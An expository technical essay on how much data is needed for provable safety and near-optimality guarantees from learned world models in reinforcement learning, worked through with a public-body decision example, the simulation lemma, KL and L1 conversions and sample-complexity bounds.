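# The data cost of provably safe decisions from learned world models

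## What a safety guarantee from a learned model promises

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts repeatedly, observes how the world changes and what reward follows, and uses that experience to choose better actions. In the model-based form, the system first estimates how the world responds to each action, then works out which actions do best under that estimate. A safety guarantee for such a system is a theorem that holds before the system has made any decisions. It limits how far the decisions can fall short of the best ones, or how much harm they can do, provided the estimate is close enough to the truth. Getting an estimate that close requires data, and some guarantees require far more than others.

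Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, start from parliaments, which regularly set tax rates and public spending and face more economic data than their members can absorb. They point out that existing checks on AI systems work after the fact. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and a system passes if none appears. This test is too weak if the harm from one bad decision can outweigh all the system's expected benefits. Before delegating a decision, a public body therefore needs to know what anyone can prove about the system's decisions and how much data the proof needs.

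### The decision problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set S of states (the situations that the decision-maker may face), a set A of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities p(s'|s,a), which give the chance that state s' comes next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The state must therefore record any past event that still affects what happens next, such as a strike last year that will affect next year's tax receipts.

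A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

E is the average over all random outcomes under that policy. V*(s) is the highest value any policy can reach from s. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues recall in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) that a policy that looks only at the current state can reach this value, so we can ignore policies with a longer memory.

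Suppose a public body makes one decision a year, distinguishing 1,000 states with 10 possible actions in each. It scores each year's welfare from 0 to 1 and uses a discount factor of 0.9, so welfare one year ahead has a weight of 0.9 and welfare ten years ahead about 0.35. The weights add up to 1/(1−0.9) = 10, so total value lies between 0 and 10. This sum is also the effective horizon, roughly the number of years that count. The body accepts a policy whose value is below the best achievable by at most a tolerance ε of 0.5, or 5% of the range. Losing 0.5 of welfare this year would use up the tolerance, as would losing 0.05 every year forever.

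With 10 choices in each of 1,000 states, there are 10^1000 possible policies, too many to try one by one. The system instead needs a world model, a function p̂ that estimates the unknown p by giving the probability of every next state for each state-action pair. There are 10,000 such pairs, each with 1,000 possible successors, so the full table holds ten million probabilities. The simplest way to fill it is to try each pair N times and record how often each next state follows. The system then computes the policy that would be best if p̂ were exactly right. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025) study this procedure in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*. It is called certainty equivalence because it treats the estimated model as certain.

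An error in p̂ can make the system choose a worse action. Suppose one action brings welfare of 0.6 this year and then leads, with equal chances, to a state worth 8 or a state worth 4. Its value is 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.0. A second action brings 0.8 and always leads to a state worth 6, so its value is 0.8 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.2. If the model puts the chance of reaching the better state at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the first action appears to be worth 6.36 and the system chooses it. The loss is 0.2, well within the tolerance. If the system makes a mistake of that size every year, the discounted total loss is 2, four times what the body agreed to accept.

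Trying each state-action pair N times requires sampling access, the ability to draw a next state from the true world for any pair at will. The literature calls this a "generative model", a term unrelated here to systems that generate text. No government has such access, since it cannot put a country into recession a hundred times to see what a tax cut does. Researchers assume it anyway because it separates the data needed for learning from the difficulty of reaching the situations one wants to learn about. Sample complexity, the number of observations a method needs to meet a guarantee, is easiest to count under this assumption.

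Samples are random, and an unlucky batch can produce a bad model however careful the method, so the guarantee allows for a failure probability δ. In Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues' formulation, a learning method must stop after finitely many samples and, with probability at least 1−δ, return a policy with V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε in every state. It must do so in every world of the given size, including the hardest one. This is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

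### Two ways to measure a model's error

The field uses two measures of how close a learned model is to the truth. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models, p and p̂, give to the same event. Over a list of outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |p(x) − p̂(x)|. Without the ½, the sum is called the L1 distance. KL divergence, Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/p̂(x) ), measures how badly p̂ predicts draws from p, in units called nats. Swapping p and p̂ generally changes the KL divergence.

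If a model gives a fair coin a 0.6 probability of heads, the total variation distance between the model and the coin is 0.1, the L1 distance is 0.2, and the KL divergence is about 0.020 nats. Now suppose the coin lands on its edge once in a thousand throws and splits the rest evenly between heads and tails, while the model gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. The total variation distance falls to 0.001, but the KL divergence is infinite because the model gives zero probability to something that happens. If the model gave the edge a probability of one in a million, still a thousand times too low, the KL divergence would be about 0.006 nats.

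Whether total variation or KL divergence is the better measure depends on what is being promised. For a promise about average welfare, overlooking a one-in-a-thousand event often matters little, and it adds little to total variation. For a promise about disasters, that event may be the only one that matters. KL divergence also easily becomes infinite in practice, because a model built by counting gives probability zero to any event missing from the sample. A world model contains 10,000 distributions, one for each pair, so a guarantee must also specify whether the average pair or the worst one has to be accurate. Berdoz and Wattenhofer set their condition on the worst pair, using KL divergence.

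### Four promises under one name

People use "provably safe" to mean at least four different promises. The table states each one for the public body over a 20-year term, where c is the yearly harm and ξ is the limit.

| Promise | In symbols | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Value close to the best | V^π(s) ≥ V*(s) − ε | Total value within 0.5 of the best achievable |
| Expected harm below a limit | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ξ | At most 0.2 crisis years on average (γ = 1) |
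| Small probability of disaster | P(a disaster in any year) ≤ ξ | At most a 1% chance of any crisis |
| Never | P(a disaster in any year) = 0 | No crisis, whatever chance brings |

When a guarantee promises only that a policy's value is close to the best possible, harm matters only as far as it lowers the welfare score. A policy can therefore cause quite a lot of harm and still meet the tolerance. For example, a policy that matches the best one except for a 4% chance of losing everything gives up at most 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 in value, which is within the tolerance of 0.5. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's approximately aligned policy relies on this type of guarantee, with social welfare as the reward.

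A limit on expected harm tracks costs separately from welfare and requires the policy to maximise welfare while keeping the expected sum of costs under ξ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this one of the most popular formulations and attributes its popularity to convenience, since the cost sum has the same mathematical form as value and existing tools carry over. Its weakness is that it limits only the average. A policy with a 1% chance of a crisis that fills all 20 years and a policy with a 20% chance of a single crisis year both have 0.2 expected crisis years. Any limit on that average therefore allows both or neither, although a crisis is twenty times as likely under the second policy.

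For a body that worries about whether a crisis happens, the probability of a crisis over the whole term is the better target. It is also harder to compute with, and Wachi and colleagues report that most work replaces it with something simpler. The usual replacement limits the expected number of crisis years, because the chance of at least one crisis year can never exceed that number. If the expected number is at most 0.01, the chance of a crisis is at most 1%. But this limit is overly cautious. It would reject the policy with the rare 20-year crisis because its expected count is 0.2, even though its chance of a crisis is exactly the permitted 1%.

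Discounting undermines even this one-way conversion. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), a paper on humanoid robots and drones, shows that the two formulations are not equivalent and calculates how much discounting weakens the guarantee. At γ = 0.9, a crisis in the twentieth year has a weight of only 0.135. With the public body's numbers in the paper's formula, a limit on average harm meant to hold the chance of disaster to 5% over 20 years permits up to 16% if the danger is concentrated at the end of the term. The paper's remedy is to tighten the limit by the same factor, here about 3.3. A public body may have good reasons to discount future welfare, but it should be cautious about applying the same γ to future catastrophes.

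A guarantee of "never" requires the harm to stay within its limit with probability one, often at every step. Wachi and colleagues find this requirement in work on planetary exploration and medical treatment, and they note that it usually reduces performance. Finite data alone cannot establish this guarantee, because a disaster too rare to appear in the sample may still be possible.

### What to settle before counting

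Even after the promise is chosen, the number of samples is meaningful only once a few more things are settled, including where the promise holds. If it holds in every state, the body can compute a policy once and follow it whatever happens. The alternative is a guarantee that covers only the current state, and Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues describe a planner of this kind. It builds a tree of possible futures from the current state, sampling one successor for each action at each step. The size of the tree depends on how far ahead the planner looks but not on the number of states, which helps when there are too many states to list. With 10 actions to choose from each year, looking 10 years ahead produces a tree with ten billion end points.

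"With probability 95%, the tolerance holds in every state" is a much stronger guarantee than "in any given state, the tolerance holds with probability 95%". Under the weaker guarantee, the tolerance may fail in as many as 50 of the 1,000 states on average. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use the weaker wording to define their aligned policy.

The body must also say which kind of randomness the promise covers. Value is an average over randomness in the world, so a policy within 0.5 of the best can still lead to a terrible decade. The failure probability δ covers randomness in the data or, if the planner draws random samples, in the planner. A lemma by Berdoz and Wattenhofer includes this second kind in the average too. If a planner's estimates are accurate with probability 1−δ, the risk of a bad estimate adds a loss in value of up to 2δ/(1−γ) times the range of total value. For the public body with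 δ = 0.05, this is 2 × 0.05 × 10 × 10 = 10, the entire range, so the bound is worthless. A 95% confidence level that would seem adequate for a single study is very loose for a planner that runs again every year. To keep the extra loss to half the tolerance, δ would have to be 0.00125.

Safety guarantees also differ in when they take effect. In the survey by Wachi and colleagues, some methods stay within the safety limit while they are still learning, and others meet it only after learning has finished. The difference hardly matters in a simulator, but when a government learns from its own live decisions, people bear the consequences of every experiment.

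### Twenty decisions at 95% each

It is easy to mistake a δ that applies to one decision for a δ that applies to the whole term. Suppose the public body replans each year from fresh, independent samples, and each year's plan comes with δ = 0.05. The probability that all 20 decisions over 20 years meet the promise is then guaranteed only to be at least 0.95^20, or about 36%.

The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. This is the union bound, also called Boole's inequality. Here the sum is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the bound guarantees only that the probability that every decision is sound is at least 1 − 1 = 0, which is true of any probability.

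The guarantee does not imply that the 20 failures are independent, and independence is hard to defend when every plan draws on the same world model and the same faulty records. If the failures were independent, all the decisions would be sound with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. Without independence, that probability can be zero. Suppose the data can turn out in 20 equally likely ways, each of which ruins a different year's decision. Each decision then fails with a probability of only 5%, but one of them is certain to fail.

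The remedy is to divide δ by the number of decisions. If each of the 20 decisions is allowed a failure probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the body has 95% confidence over all 20 years together, whether or not the failures are independent. Mestres and colleagues divide the allowed probability of disaster in the same way, limiting it to δ/(T+1) at each of T+1 steps. In their analysis of training, confidence likewise falls linearly, to 1 − Kδ̄ after K updates of the policy, where δ̄ is the failure probability of a single update. A version of the lemma by Berdoz and Wattenhofer gives confidence 1 − 2kδ when the analysis follows the planner for k steps, which reaches zero after ten steps at δ = 0.05. A body with no fixed term can allow decision number t a failure probability of δ/(t(t+1)), so that the probabilities add up to no more than δ however long it goes on deciding.

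How hard the remedy is to apply depends on which probability one divides. Dividing δ, the chance that the data are unrepresentative, requires relatively little extra data, because sample counts usually grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ. In the bound that Mestres and colleagues give for the number of trial runs, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0025 raises the requirement by at most 68%. Lowering the limit on the chance of an actual disaster from 5% to 0.25% a year requires a policy that is that much safer, and if no such policy exists, more data will not produce one.

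An organization that learns one policy from one data set and never changes it does not have to add up failure probabilities, provided that its guarantee covers every state. If the data were good, the tolerance holds in whatever state comes up, so a single δ covers the whole term. This is a practical reason to gather the data needed for a guarantee in every state when the number of states is small enough.

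The body first states its promise, specifying the states, the kind of chance involved and the length of the term. It then derives from the tolerance how accurate p̂ must be, and from that accuracy how many samples it needs. It checks whether the assumptions behind the count, especially those about sampling access, describe its own situation. Often the data are already fixed, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer expect for most realistic settings, and the body instead uses the accuracy that current knowledge allows to derive the smallest tolerance anyone can claim. It needs that figure before it can decide whether the policy may make the decisions, block the worst of them, or give advice.

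## Turning a tolerance into a required model accuracy

The public body has a tolerance of 0.5 and needs to know how accurate p̂ must be to meet it. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced a theorem that connects the two, the simulation lemma, in 2002 in work on exploration. The lemma limits the gap between any fixed policy's value in the true world, V^π, and its value in the model, V̂^π.

The limit depends on two errors. The transition error ε_T is the largest L1 distance between p and p̂ in any state-action pair, and the reward error ε_R is the largest mistake in any expected yearly reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original result as

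|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²), for every state s and every policy π.

### Deriving the lemma

A policy's value is this year's reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. This holds in the world and in the model:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s')V(s')

V̂(s) = r̂(s) + γ Σ p̂(s')V̂(s')

Here p and p̂ are the next-state probabilities for the action that the policy takes in s. Subtract the second line from the first. The rewards differ by at most ε_R. To compare the two sums, add and subtract γ Σ p̂(s')V(s'), which splits their difference into two parts:

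γ Σ (p(s') − p̂(s'))V(s') + γ Σ p̂(s')(V(s') − V̂(s'))

The first part applies wrong probabilities to correct values, which lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Because p and p̂ each sum to 1, subtracting the same constant from every value does not change this part. Subtracting the midpoint of the range makes every value at most 1/(2(1−γ)) in absolute value, so the first part is at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)).

The second part is a discounted average of the value errors in the next states. Let D be the largest value error in any state. The second part is then at most γD, and altogether

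D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD.

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma.

The transition error is multiplied by two factors of 1/(1−γ). The first is the largest possible difference in value between two states, since the model may move probability from a state worth 10 to a state worth 0. The second is the discounted number of years, also 10, over which the model can repeat the mistake. A reward error has only the second factor, because misjudging one year's welfare does not change where the country goes next. The ½ corrects for L1 distance counting misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess. The γ appears because a transition error has no effect until the following year.

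*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) makes the first factor explicit by writing the lemma with V_max, the largest possible value, in place of one 1/(1−γ). The proof needs only the difference in value between the best and worst states. If the body knew that the values of any two states differ by at most 2 under any policy, it could replace the 10 with 2 and accept a transition error five times as large. It would have to justify this bound independently of the model it was checking.

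### Why the best policy in the model can lose twice as much

The lemma compares one policy in two worlds. The body cares about two policies in one world: the best policy π*, which it does not know, and the policy π̂ that is best in the model. Lobel and Parr connect them by passing through the model:

V^π* − V^π̂ = (V^π* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π* − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂)

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. Each of the other brackets is at most D. The loss can reach 2D if the model underestimates the value of the truly best policy by D and overestimates the value of the chosen policy by D. If the planner stops early with a policy that is 0.1 below the best in the model, the loss can reach 2D + 0.1.

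For γ = 0.9, the lemma gives D ≤ 10ε_R + 45ε_T, and the condition for the tolerance is

20ε_R + 90ε_T ≤ 0.5.

If the body knows its welfare scores exactly, ε_T can be at most 0.0056. For each of the 10,000 state-action pairs, this limits the total error across all 1,000 possible next states. Where two next states are equally likely, the model must estimate each probability at between 49.7% and 50.3%. A model that estimates 60%, like the one in the earlier example of a mistaken choice, has an L1 error of 0.2, which is 36 times the limit. If the welfare scores are off by up to 0.01 a year, this subtracts 0.2 from the tolerance, and the limit on ε_T falls to 0.0033.

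The doubling can happen even in a simple case. Suppose the country is in a good state worth 1 a year, and the only other state is a permanent collapse worth 0. Under action A, the good state lasts forever. Under action B, it has a 0.56% chance of collapsing each year. The model gives both actions a 0.28% annual risk of collapse, which is an L1 error of 0.0056 for each. The two actions then look identical, so the system may choose B. Action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9944) = 9.52, so the body loses 0.48 of the 0.5 that the bound allows.

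A longer horizon tightens the requirement. If the body always accepts a loss of 5% of the range of total value, the limit on ε_T is 0.05(1−γ)/γ, which falls to 0.0026 at γ = 0.95 and to 0.0005 at γ = 0.99. Deciding for a fixed term without discounting makes little difference. Lobel and Parr also give the finite version of the original lemma, ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H−1)/4 for H steps. Over 20 years, where 5% of the range equals 1, the limit on ε_T is 0.0053.

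### The tight bound

The original lemma overstates how errors build up. It allows the model to misplace a fraction ε_T/2 of the probability each year and adds these fractions together. With ε_T = 0.1, the total is 5% after one year, 100% after 20 years and an impossible 150% after 30.

Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the world's and the model's distributions, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. Two distributions at L1 distance ε_T have an overlap of 1 − ε_T/2. Each year, at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap remains, so after t years it is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. With ε_T = 0.1, this bound is 36% after 20 years, and it never falls below zero.

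Where the distributions overlap, the model can misjudge a year's reward by at most ε_R. Where they do not, it can be wrong by at most 1, the whole range of yearly reward. Adding up the discounted years gives

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

Lobel and Parr prove that the bound cannot be made smaller by constructing a case that reaches it exactly. The true world has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, and never moves between them. In the model, the good state has reward 1−ε_R and moves to the bad state with probability ε_T/2 each year. The good state is worth 1/(1−γ) in the world and (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)) in the model, and the difference is the bound. The chance of leaving the good state acts like heavier discounting, since both reduce the weight of each successive year by a constant factor.

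The table compares the two bounds for the public body, with rewards known exactly. Each figure is the largest error in the value of one policy, on a scale of 0 to 10.

| L1 error ε_T | Original lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0056 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 6.9 |

The original lemma is very loose for large errors, and beyond ε_T = 0.22 its bound exceeds the whole range of value. For small errors the two bounds nearly agree. Lobel and Parr show that the original is the first-order expansion of their bound around zero error, which makes it the best linear approximation there. A body with a tight tolerance needs a small error, so the new bound only raises the L1 error it may accept from 0.0056 to 0.0057.

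The collapse example puts an upper limit on the permitted error. With an ε_T of 0.0058, choosing action B would lose the full 0.5, so no better proof could raise the permitted error above about 0.0058 as long as the guarantee has to hold in every world and for every model within the stated error. A body that wants a looser requirement has to know more about its world or about how its model's errors arose.

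The second kind of knowledge can help a great deal. In the collapse example, the errors fall where they do the most damage, but errors from random sampling have no tendency to do so. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) proves that planning in a sampled model can give a near-optimal policy even with too few samples to estimate the transition probabilities accurately. An L1 error of 0.0056 is sufficient for any model, however it was built, but a model built from fresh random samples may not need to be that accurate.

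### From L1 distance to KL divergence

Some guarantees, including Berdoz and Wattenhofer's, state their condition in KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality converts it. In the form that *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) gives,

KL(p‖p̂) ≥ 2·TV(p, p̂)²,

where TV is total variation distance, half the L1 distance. Keeping the L1 distance below ε_T therefore only takes a KL divergence of at most ε_T²/2. For the public body this is 0.0056²/2, or about 0.000015 nats, in every state-action pair. Because of the square, halving the tolerance divides the permitted divergence by four.

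The conversion is nearly exact for events with even odds, but for rare events it sets a much stricter limit than necessary. The earlier model of a fair coin has a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, so Pinsker's inequality bounds its total variation distance at 0.101, close to the true distance of 0.1. In the collapse example, the model assigns a 0.28% probability to a collapse that never happens under action A. Its L1 error is just within the limit, but its KL divergence is 0.0028 nats, about 180 times the converted limit. To meet that limit, the model's probability of collapse would have to be below about 1 in 65,000.

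The inequality guarantees a small L1 distance when the KL divergence is small, but Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012), in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls*, note that no general bound is possible in the other direction. For the coin that sometimes lands on its edge, a model that rules out the edge has an L1 error of only 0.002, well within the body's limit, but its KL divergence is infinite because the ratio p(x)/p̂(x) inside the logarithm is infinite. The model therefore fails any finite limit on KL divergence, however accurate its other entries are.

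The usual repair for a model built by counting is to give every next state a small positive probability, including those missing from the sample. If the smallest probability in the model is α, then KL(p‖p̂) is at most the sum of the squared differences divided by α, a bound that also appears in *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes*. With 1,000 possible next states, α cannot exceed 0.001, so the bound multiplies the squared errors by at least 1,000. The body can make the divergence finite this way, but making it as small as 0.000015 nats is much harder.

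### Acting greedily on approximate values

So far the system has solved its model exactly. Many systems instead estimate how much each action is worth, for instance with a neural network or by looking a few years ahead, and in each state take the action with the highest estimate. This is called acting greedily. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, bound the resulting loss. If every estimated action value is within e of the true optimal one, the greedy policy loses at most 2e/(1−γ). If the system instead estimates state values to within e, and knows the true rewards and transitions for one step ahead, the policy loses at most 2γe/(1−γ).

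The proof resembles that of the simulation lemma. Let L be the greedy policy's largest loss from any state. In the state where that loss occurs, the chosen action had an estimated value at least as high as the best action's. Each estimate is off by at most e, so the chosen action's true value is at most 2e lower. From the next state, the policy loses at most L, discounted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2e + γL, which gives L ≤ 2e/(1−γ).

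For the public body, the limit is 20e. If its action values are off by 0.1, it may each year choose an action worth 0.2 less than the best one, and lose 2 in total. To stay within the tolerance of 0.5, it must know each action's value to within 0.025, which is 0.25% of the range.

Combining this result with the simulation lemma makes the requirement on the model ten times as strict. The lemma puts the value estimates within 45ε_T of the truth, and acting greedily on them multiplies this error by 20. The model must therefore satisfy 900ε_T ≤ 0.5, which limits its L1 error to about 0.00056. When the system has solved its model exactly, however, the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) comes only from combining the two bounds. Acting greedily on the model's exact optimal values is the same as following the model's optimal policy, whose loss is at most 90ε_T by the argument in the section on doubling. Agarwal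 and colleagues also avoid the extra factor in their analysis of sampled models.

The factor is harder to avoid when the estimates contain errors of their own. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use a planner that estimates action values afresh at each decision and picks the action with the highest estimate, so their accuracy condition is stricter.

Computing e requires the optimal values, which are unknown in practice. Singh and Yee point to a substitute: δ, the largest change in any state's value when every value is updated once using the true rewards and transitions. The error e is then at most δ/(1−γ). This adds another factor of the horizon, so the public body would need a δ of at most 0.0028. Because it can update only with p̂, the check would measure how well the values fit the model, and the simulation lemma would still be needed to account for the model's own error.

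### Averaging the error over visited states

Requiring an L1 error of 0.0056 in all 10,000 pairs seems wasteful when a policy may hardly ever visit most of them. Several papers from 2026 replace the largest error with an average. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, weight the error in each pair by the share of discounted time that the policy spends there in the real world. The rest of the lemma stays the same. With rewards from 0 to 1, it becomes

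|V^π − V̂^π| ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × (average total variation error over visited pairs).

Suppose the public body's policy spends 1% of its discounted time in crisis states, and the model's total variation error is 0.2 in those states and 0.00075 elsewhere. The average error is then 0.0027, just below the 0.0028 that the body needs. The bound on this policy's value therefore still holds, even though the model's error in crisis states is about 70 times what the worst-case condition permits.

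The average error holds only for the starting conditions that produced it. Chen and colleagues show that, from other starting states, it can grow by a factor of up to the largest ratio between the new visiting frequencies and the old ones. If a shock puts the country into a crisis, and the share of discounted time that the policy spends in crisis states rises from 1% to 60%, the ratio is 60. The average error could then rise to 0.16, and the bound on the value error to almost 15, on a scale that ends at 10. If the policy never visited those states before the shock, no finite factor applies. A public body probably cares most about its policy's decisions in a crisis.

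The average is also taken under one policy, but the doubling argument needs it for two, the unknown best policy and the policy that the system selects because it scores well in the model. A policy can score well because the model is wrong about the states it visits. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about a single crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. Training a model to fit its data well on average does not prevent this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a model trained to high likelihood need not produce a policy with a high return.

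Dann and colleagues propose a requirement between the two extremes. They treat the model's error in each state-action pair as a reward and search for the policy that collects the most of it in the real world. That policy's total bounds the value error of every policy under consideration, so errors in pairs that every policy rarely reaches count for little. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The search requires running policies in the real world because they lead to places where the model predicts badly. This is harmless in a simulated control task, but a government could not reasonably do it.

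Without such a search, one needs a coverage constant κ such that no policy visits any pair more than κ times as often as that pair appears in the data. Dann and colleagues say the guarantee is void if the data miss the states that a policy will visit.

In practice, people often use the averaged lemma to decide where to look for errors, without calculating the bound. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had the language model GPT-6.1 Sol manage two workers in Cairo over chat to build desk lamps. They built a simulation of the job from the transcripts, then used it to test GPT-6.1 Sol again, along with a second model, Claude Opus 5.5. They prove a version of the lemma that weights each error by how often the system under test reaches it, which is their reason for building the simulation from a real attempt. They do not estimate the errors, and they state that the bound gives no numerical guarantee.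 Estimating even a single rate can require a lot of data. Technicians missed a promised time in 3 of 5 cases, and Ahmed and Khalil calculate that estimating this rate to within 0.1 would take about 65 cases, or 13 such projects.

### Recognising a failed conversion

A conversion has clearly failed when its bound exceeds the whole range of value. If the model has an L1 error of 0.2 in its worst pair, the doubled lemma bounds the public body's loss at 90 × 0.2 = 18. This bound is true but uninformative, because no policy can lose more than 10. The doubled lemma's bound reaches 10 at an L1 error of about 0.11, and the doubled tight bound reaches it at about 0.22.

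Some papers cap their bounds, which makes it harder to notice when a bound has become uninformative. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) limits the total variation distance after H steps to min{1, Hε}, where ε is the error per step. At an error of 0.05 a year, this bound reaches 1 in year 20. It still looks like a valid result, but 1 is the largest possible distance, so the bound rules nothing out. Pinsker's inequality also rules nothing out once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, because its bound is then 1 or more. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a tighter bound above 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). That bound always stays below 1, but at 3 nats it is already 0.97.

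Other failures come from mixing conventions. If the body mistook the 0.0056 limit on L1 distance for a limit on total variation, its guaranteed limit on loss would be 1 instead of 0.5. Chen and colleagues let rewards run from −R_max to R_max, which doubles their constant. One of the bounds in Dann and colleagues' paper shows only one factor of 1/(1−γ) because the second is inside κ. They count visits as a discounted total, which adds up to 10 at γ = 0.9, so κ is at least 10 even with perfect data.

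A bound can also be well within the range and still be useless. When the model is fixed, the body works backwards from the model's error to the smallest tolerance it can claim. With an L1 error of 0.05 in the worst pair, the doubled tight bound gives a tolerance of 3.7. If the body has independent grounds to believe that its current practice is within 2 of the best achievable, this guarantee is no reason for it to change.

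## Counting the samples when every situation can be tried

A model with an L1 error of at most 0.0056 in every state-action pair is accurate enough for the public body's tolerance of 0.5. The number of samples needed to learn such a model depends on how the body can gather them, and is easiest to work out under sampling access. No government has sampling access, and weaker forms of access only raise the number, so the figures below are the least a government should expect to need in a difficult world.

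### Learning the whole model

The direct route is to try each pair N times and use the observed frequencies as p̂. The frequency of a next state with true probability p(s') is typically off by about √(p(s')/N). The sum of these errors over S possible next states is largest when all of them are equally likely, and then comes to about √(S/N). Setting this equal to ε_T gives

N ≈ S/ε_T² = 1,000/0.0056² ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷

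samples per pair, or 3.2 × 10¹¹ for all 10,000 pairs.

That count controls the typical error. For 95% confidence that all 10,000 distributions are accurate at once, each may fail with probability at most 0.05/10,000. An inequality that Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 then gives N = 2(S ln 2 + ln(10,000/0.05))/ε_T², or 4.6 × 10⁷ samples per pair. The first term in the brackets is 693 and the second is 12, so requiring high confidence adds little to the count.

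Only next states that can occur count towards S. If each pair had 20 possible next states, the sample count for the typical error would fall to about 650,000, and the body would not need to know in advance which 20.

### Learning only what the planner uses

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a good policy needs far less data than a good model. If the body plans accurately in the model built by counting, the policy is within ε of the best in every state, with probability at least 1−δ, once

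N ≥ cγ ln(cSA/((1−γ)δ)) / ((1−γ)³ε²),

where c is a constant that they leave unspecified. Without the constant and the logarithm, this is 1/((1−γ)³ε²) = 1,000/0.25 = 4,000 samples per pair, or 40 million in total. The logarithm is about 14.5 for the body, so with c = 1 the full expression gives 52,000 per pair.

With 52,000 samples and 1,000 equally likely next states, the model's L1 error is still about 0.11, twenty times the limit from the simulation lemma. The policy can still be good because the planner uses p̂ only to compute the expected future value, Σ p̂(s')V(s'). For a fixed V, this is an average of N draws of a number between 0 and 10, so its standard error is at most 5/√N, or 0.02 here, regardless of the number of states. The model overestimates the chance of some good states and underestimates the chance of others, and these errors largely cancel. The simulation lemma does not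 assume this cancellation because it applies to every model with the stated error.

V comes from the same data as p̂, so the planner may choose a policy because random errors made it look better. Proving that the estimates are accurate for all policies at once would solve this, but it would bring back the factor of S, because the body has 10^1000 policies and a union bound over them adds ln(10^1000) ≈ 2,300 to the logarithm.

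Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by comparing the model with altered copies of itself. In the copy for state s, a system that reaches s stays there forever and collects a fixed total u. The values in this copy do not depend on the samples drawn in s, so the errors in those samples average out as they would for a fixed V. If u equals the value of s in the original model, the copy and the original give every state the same value, and an error in u changes each value by at most the size of that error. A grid of about 100 values of u per state is enough at γ = 0.9, and adds only about 4.6 to the logarithm.

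The second saving comes from a limit on the variance of total reward. Total reward lies between 0 and 10, so its variance cannot exceed 25. That variance is a discounted sum of the yearly variances in the value of the next state. A standard deviation of 5 every year, the largest the range allows, would make the sum 107, well over the limit of 25. If the standard deviation is the same each year, it can be at most 2.4. Without this limit, if each year's estimate of future value could be as uncertain as the range allows and these uncertainties added up over the whole horizon, the count would be 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²), or 40,000 per pair. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) removes one factor of 1/(1−γ) by combining the limit with an inequality that depends on the variance of the draws instead of their range.

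The direct route takes about 8,100 times as many samples as the figure of 4,000. A factor of 1,000 comes from learning whole distributions, and most of the remaining factor of about 8 comes from ignoring the limit on variance.

### How the count fell

Researchers took about two decades to lower the horizon's exponent to 3. A table by Agarwal and colleagues begins with a 1999 method by Kearns and Singh, whose sample count grew with the seventh power of 1/(1−γ). For the public body that means 40 million samples per pair, and the result covered only worlds that satisfy an extra condition on how freely the system moves between states. In 2013, Azar, Munos and Kappen proved a fifth power, or 400,000 samples per pair. They also proved a third power, but only for tolerances up to 1/√((1−γ)S), which is 0.1 for the body. Two 2018 papers by Sidford and colleagues gave a fourth power and then a third.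 The third-power result holds for tolerances up to 1 and uses a more elaborate algorithm that estimates values without building a model.

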